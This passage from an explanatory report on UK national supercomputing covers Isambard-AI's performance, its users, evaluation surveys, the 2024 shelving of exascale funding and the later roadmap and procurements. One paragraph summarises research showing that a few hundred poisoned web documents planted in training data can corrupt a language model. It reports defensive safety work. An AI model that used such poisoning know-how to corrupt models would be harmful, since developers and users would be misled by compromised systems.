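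The rest is the difference between theoretical and measured speed. Isambard-AI sustained 78% of its 64-bit peak during the test, which apparently did not use the whole machine. TOP500 lists 34,272 cores for the 168 chips of the first phase, or 204 per chip, so the 1,028,160 cores listed for the full system correspond to 5,040 of the machine's 5,448 chips. If all 5,448 chips performed as well as those tested, Isambard-AI would reach about 234 petaflops. An exaflop would take about 23,000 of these chips.

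In the first-phase entry, the 168 chips drew 117 kilowatts on Linpack, about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate the full machine would draw 3.8 megawatts, which leaves some of the 5 megawatts for storage and cooling.

Isambard-AI is nonetheless a fast computer for simulation. It is about 11 times as fast as ARCHER2 on the Linpack benchmark and not far short of the 250 petaflops that the panel wanted from the first phase of the exascale system. The UK still needed the exascale system, because AI projects take up most of Isambard-AI's time and many British simulation programs could not yet run on GPUs.

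### What researchers have done with them

Isambard-AI attracted close to 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol. One of the clearest results came from the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a language model's training data to corrupt its behaviour, and found that a few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than they had expected. Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker could plausibly publish that many pages. Experiments like this need a large machine because researchers have to train models on deliberately corrupted data.

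Other projects have produced tools. A team led by Pontus Stenetorp at University College London trained UK-LLM, a language model that supports Welsh, Scots Gaelic, Cornish and other languages that large international developers often neglect. In Bristol, researchers trained a system to watch dairy cows through cameras around a farm. Cows hide signs of illness, but the system can detect small changes in behaviour and alert the farmer early. The university does not give an error rate for the cattle system or test scores for UK-LLM, so it is hard to judge how well either works.

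### What the evaluation found

London Economics examined how the AIRR was set up and its first period of operation, and surveyed its users. Salmon reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they spent getting access. Around two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Salmon does not give the number of respondents or the response rate, so it is unclear how many projects the two-fifths represents.

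The survey is reasonable evidence that the service works for the people who get access, but weak evidence that the investment was worthwhile. Users pay nothing for computing time, so when they say that the benefits exceed the costs, they are counting their own effort and not the £300 million. A "new innovation" could be anything from improved software to a product on sale. The survey also leaves out researchers who applied unsuccessfully, some of whom may have done similar work on other machines.

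A separate survey in May 2026 addressed the central question more directly. In it, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work that they could not have done without free access, according to Olson's Bloomberg column *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026). But they had an obvious interest in saying so. A more convincing study would compare applicants who narrowly won time with those who narrowly missed out. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that the selectors rank applications by quality, so they may already have the information for such a study.

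London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied but that demand was "starting to already appear constrained", particularly as the Sovereign AI fund began to allocate time to start-ups. The University of Bristol says every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both can be true, because each call offers only part of the machine's time and the university's statement also covers a later period.

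The shortage is clearer now. Olson reported that Isambard-AI was running at more than 90% of capacity, above the 80% the panel had considered close to the practical maximum. At 90%, the machine supplies about 43 million GPU-hours a year. Companies receive roughly a quarter of that, about 11 million, while the start-ups that applied to Sovereign AI asked for 67 million in three months. Applicants tend to ask for as much as they can when computing is free, but even a third of the hours requested would use up the companies' share for two years.

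### Why the machines are falling down the rankings

Salmon reports that between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on the Top500 and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Both fell because other countries and companies installed faster systems. Neither machine had become slower, and Narayan's answer gives the same chip counts for April 2026 as for the launch. They might have fallen further in a year with more new systems, since TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 on the November list, the fewest ever.

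TOP500's *Dawn* entry shows the machine falling from 41st in 2023 to 92nd two years later, with its speed unchanged at 19.5 petaflops. ARCHER2 had ranked 28th in November 2022 with almost the same speed. Isambard-AI would have to double its speed to enter the top ten, because the tenth-placed machine, Alps in Switzerland, runs at 434.9 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a system called Zenith as Cambridge's contribution, part of the expansion that followed the first two machines.

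A lower rank does not reduce what researchers can do with the machine, and the Top500 is a poor guide to its standing in AI. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said at the launch that Isambard-AI "propels the UK to the forefront of AI discovery", according to the University of Bristol. Measured by hardware, the leading companies have moved further ahead. In 2022 Meta was using about seven times as many GPUs as the panel recommended for the whole AIRR. Olson reported that by December 2026 Anthropic had access to more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips through a single agreement. That is about 34 times as many accelerators as Isambard-AI and Dawn have combined.

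## Why was exascale funding withdrawn in 2024, and what replaced it?

In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including the exascale machine. It argued that the money had never been in the department's budget. The evidence supports that explanation for the exascale machine, although ministers could still have chosen to fund it. Within a year the government had promised more money than it had withdrawn, but on a slower timetable. The replacement computer in Edinburgh is due in early 2028, and in December 2026 it still had no supplier.

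### What the Conservatives had announced

In the March 2023 Budget, the government promised about £900 million, with £800 million for exascale and £100 million for the AIRR. In October 2023 it chose the University of Edinburgh to host the exascale machine. At the start of November it raised the AIRR budget to £300 million to pay for Isambard-AI and Dawn, and in the Autumn Statement later that month it promised a further £500 million.

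According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, the August 2024 decision removed £800 million for exascale and another £500 million for the AIRR. Computer Weekly's *Labour axes £1.3bn AI funding promised by the Conservatives* reported that the government had already distributed the AIRR's first £300 million, so work on Isambard-AI and Dawn continued.

| Date | Promise | Amount | Position in December 2026 |
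|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Exascale computer | £800m | Shelved August 2024 |
| March–November 2023 | AIRR, first phase | £300m | Paid for Isambard-AI and Dawn |
| November 2023 | AIRR, further expansion | £500m | Shelved August 2024 |
| June 2025 | New national supercomputer, Edinburgh | up to £750m | Procurement under way |
| July 2025 | AIRR expansion to 2030 | over £1bn | Partly committed |

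### Had the money ever been budgeted?

DSIT said the previous government had announced the exascale project in a Budget but had included no new funding for it in its spending plans, according to DCD, a trade publication on data centres. Three days before news of the withdrawal broke, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had told MPs that there was a £22 billion gap in the public finances and that she wanted £3.1 billion of savings from departments.

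Andrew Griffith, the Conservative shadow secretary, replied to BBC News that when the election was called, officials expected DSIT to underspend its budget for that financial year. Both accounts can be true, because an underspend covers a single year, while an exascale computer would have been paid for over several years. The spare money might have kept preparations going, but it could not have paid for the machine.

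UKRI's statements support DSIT's account. In an undated notice on its plans for large computers, written after the government had picked Bristol and Cambridge for the AIRR, UKRI said it was preparing its case for funding beyond the current spending review period. It had made no decision, and any project would proceed only "once funding has been identified". In a 2023 notice, UKRI told suppliers to expect a possible purchase of exascale hardware worth £348 million before VAT, but stressed that this was not a call for competition. With VAT, the hardware would have used about half of the £800 million. The rest was presumably for building work, electricity and staff.

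John Womersley, a former head of a national research council who was advising the University of Edinburgh, said that people there "knew this wasn't nailed down but believed it would likely go ahead", according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024).

The Conservatives had named a host and a price for the exascale machine, but there was no contract, supplier competition or identified source of funds. There is less evidence about the AIRR's £500 million. Computer Weekly reported DSIT's point about spending plans only in relation to the supercomputer, and said just that the further AIRR money would not be coming.

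### The objections

Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine, and its principal, Peter Mathieson, asked for an urgent meeting with the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle. The building is probably Computer Room 4 at the university's data centre. EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, dates the room to December 2020 and says it was added to support a regional data facility. If so, most of the spending came before the government had promised a machine, but EPCC is now enlarging the room for the replacement, so the money was not wasted.

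Womersley compared the decision to Rishi Sunak's cancellation of the northern leg of the HS2 railway, and said it showed that the Treasury was in charge. But he also gave Times Higher Education a reason not to spend too much on one very fast machine: for every problem that needs an exascale computer, ten need a tenth of the power and a hundred need a hundredth. The review's finding that only a small proportion of users needed an exaflop supports his argument.

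In *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024), Peter Coveney of University College London and Roger Highfield, science director of the Science Museum, accepted that the plans were underfunded but objected that the UK had no plan that could survive a change of minister. The United States, Japan, China and the EU had each prepared for exascale for more than a decade. In *National Supercomputing* (2025), Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, dates the first draft of the UK's exascale business case to August 2019, five years before the government shelved the project.

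Coveney and Highfield also accused the previous government of treating GPUs as useful only for AI. They wrote that policymakers had kept simulation researchers at arm's length from Isambard-AI, even though some simulation programs already ran on more than 40,000 GPUs. This is a good argument for letting AI and simulation researchers share machines. Their claim that cloud computers are "nowhere near powerful enough" is weaker, because Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system, was then third on the Top500. Their point about the cost of renting from American companies matches what researchers had told the review.

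Sue Daley of techUK, who had sat on the review panel, told BBC News that the government needed to put forward new proposals quickly. In September 2024 UKRI described the exascale project as "paused, not cancelled".

### How the funding returned

A week before the cuts became public, the government had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan, delivered in January 2025, recommended expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. This restored the AI half of the programme first. In May 2025 Parsons still had no news on exascale, and warned of a "high risk" that the UK would have no national supercomputer once ARCHER2 closed.

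The June 2025 Spending Review then committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* included this in a package of up to £2 billion by 2030, along with over £1 billion for the AIRR. Edinburgh was promised at least £50 million less than in 2023, and the AIRR's expansion at least twice as much.

The new plan for Edinburgh does not include a commitment to reach an exaflop. DSIT wrote that the machine's projected capacity would put it among the "top 5 supercomputers of today". Eagle ranked fifth on the June 2025 Top500 at 561 petaflops, so a machine with little more than half an exaflop could meet that description.

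Parsons wanted the government to aim for at least two exaflops. The 2024 exascale design had 24,000 GPUs, but he expected 8,000 to 12,000 newer ones to reach an exaflop by early 2027. A machine with fewer chips would have less total memory and could only hold smaller simulations, so he argued that the UK needed a faster target just to get the same amount of science done. He also noted that Finland's new system had just received €612 million, although the British economy is 11 times the size of Finland's.

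### The targets for 2030

The roadmap's main numerical target is to raise the AIRR from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. AI exaflops are a different measure from the exaflops in the review's exascale target. Isambard-AI alone is rated at 21 AI exaflops, so the baseline includes little or none of Dawn's capacity.

DSIT illustrates the unit with a billion people using calculators but does not specify the precision of the arithmetic. Isambard-AI's rating is for 8-bit numbers, but many newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice the speed. If the government counts 4-bit operations in 2030, it could reach 420 with about half the hardware.

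The target also depends on computing getting much cheaper. Isambard-AI cost £211 million to build. At the same price per exaflop, the extra 399 AI exaflops would cost about £4 billion, roughly four times the sum in the roadmap. Prices could plausibly fall that far by 2030, especially if part of the fall comes from measuring performance at lower numerical precision. But the budget leaves little room for running costs. DSIT also expects annual investment to pass £300 million only in 2029, so much of the capacity will probably arrive late in the period.

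A twentyfold rise in five years means doubling about every 14 months. That is slightly faster than the long-run growth of the world's top supercomputer, but far slower than the six-month doubling the review quoted for the largest AI models.

The roadmap also forecasts that the UK will need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data-centre capacity by 2030, three times what it had in 2025. Private companies would build nearly all of this, much of it in "AI Growth Zones", where the government helps with planning and power. By 2030, DSIT wants a core group of sites each able to serve at least 500 MW of demand, and at least one that exceeds 1 GW. A 500 MW site would use 100 times as much power as the site that houses Isambard-AI.

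### The roadmap against the review's request

The panel wanted a ten-year vision in 2023 and a roadmap by spring 2024. The roadmap came out more than a year late, after a change of government, and its funding runs only to 2030.

| The review's request | The 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|
| One exaflop by 2026 | A "top 5" machine in Edinburgh in 2027 |
| At least 3,000 accelerators by summer 2023 | 420 AI exaflops by 2030 |
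| A national coordinating body by 2024 | A network of National Supercomputing Centres, starting with EPCC, and a users' forum |
| A project to connect public systems and cloud by 2025 | "AIRRPORT", a single entry point to the AIRR, and rented cloud capacity |
| Funding for skills | Training for research software engineers and software challenges from 2026 |
| Work with international partners | Fuller use of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, and links with Canada and France |

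The roadmap keeps most of the review's themes and adds a multi-year funding model with regular replacement of old machines, which Coveney and Highfield had asked for. The need was obvious by then, since most of the UK's public systems were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Coordination looks weaker than the panel wanted, because the roadmap spreads it across several centres and a forum. techUK welcomed the roadmap's direction but found too little detail on how the government would bring together scattered talent, infrastructure and governance.

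The two documents also differ on who should get computing time. The panel wanted every AI researcher in the country to have access to a few accelerators. DSIT keeps a track for general use but prefers "big bets over small wins", and guarantees capacity for the AI Security Institute and the government's Sovereign AI Unit. Concentrating computing time on a few large projects makes sense if they produce most of the benefit, but DSIT offers no evidence that they do.

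### Edinburgh and the gap after ARCHER2

UKRI (2025) told suppliers in October 2025 that it would soon tender for the Edinburgh hardware. It later decided that the purchase was exempt from the Procurement Act 2023 and dropped the process it had outlined, but the purchase continued under a different legal route. EPCC reports that the procurement started at the end of July 2026 and that it expects to announce a winner in early 2027.

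The machine's speed will depend on the winning bid. EPCC expects a large GPU system similar to those the EU is installing. Its extension of Computer Room 4 will raise the room's capacity from 6 MW to 30 MW, with 24 MW for the supercomputer. On the Linpack test, Isambard-AI's chips deliver about 60 petaflops per megawatt, so even that older design could reach well over an exaflop in Edinburgh. The budget is therefore more likely than the power supply to prevent the UK from having an exascale machine there.

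According to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), builders had completed the steel frame by September 2026 and the computer should be running in early 2028. The roadmap's date was 2027, and the original exascale machine was due in 2025. The new date is tight, because a contract signed in early 2027 would mean a working machine in the second half of 2028 if delivery took the 18 months that suppliers had quoted to the review. EPCC hopes for a quicker handover because it is taking part in the procurement for the first time.

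Parsons writes in EPCC's newsletter that scientists have used the delay to adapt many common programs to GPUs, and that several important ones will be ready on the first day. The panel had proposed building the exascale system in two phases partly to allow time for this work.

The delay leaves ARCHER2's users with a gap of 13 to 16 months between services. The government extended the current service beyond its expected closure in 2025, but the user documentation for ARCHER2 (2026) gives 20 November 2026 as the end of access. The new service is due in the first quarter of 2028. Parsons calls UKRI's decision to close the machine so early inexplicable. He has an interest in keeping it open, but the 2023 review had warned of such a gap.

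NERC, the research council for environmental science, advised its researchers to look for other public machines or commercial services in the meantime. UKRI has designated six smaller systems as National Compute Resources and is moving some existing ARCHER2 projects to them. New applicants had few options when ARCHER2's guide to the alternatives was written, because only one of the six, Cirrus in Edinburgh, was open to academics in general. One other took industrial users, and the remaining four, including the new Zenith machine in Cambridge, had no general access.

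### A separate £750 million AI supercomputer

In June 2026 the government announced a second £750 million machine, which is easily confused with the one in Edinburgh. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) describes it as a computer for the AIRR that combines several types of chip. The government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, published the same day, lists the Edinburgh service as "in addition to" the plan. Edinburgh's machine is mainly for high-precision modelling and simulation, while the AIRR machine is for AI. The AIRR machine is due to be fully deployed in 2030. It had no site at the announcement, and DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* invited organisations to offer one.

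Specialised chips account for £400 million of the AI machine's budget, which is more than half. The first £150 million is an advance market commitment, in which the government agrees to buy a product before it is on the market if it meets a set specification. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) announced in early December that contracts worth £146.8 million had gone to the British companies Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The plan had promised the awards for the summer. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported that the first phase, including these chips, is scheduled for early 2028.

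This is partly industrial policy, and it carries a risk for researchers. The £150 million is for chips that run trained models, so they may be of little use to researchers who need to train one. Programs written for NVIDIA's GPUs may also need adapting to run on them. If the government counts these chips towards the target of 420 AI exaflops, it could meet the target without a twentyfold increase in training capacity.

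Rented cloud computing is meant to supply another part of the expansion. Find a Tender, the government's site for procurement notices, lists a planned contract worth £250 million including VAT, running from March 2026 to March 2030, with a reserved core of capacity and an option to buy more. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) shows that the department was still consulting suppliers on 4 February, so the March start date was optimistic. Together, the cloud contract and the AI supercomputer come to £1 billion, so the supercomputer is probably the largest part of the AIRR expansion promised in 2025 rather than an addition to it.
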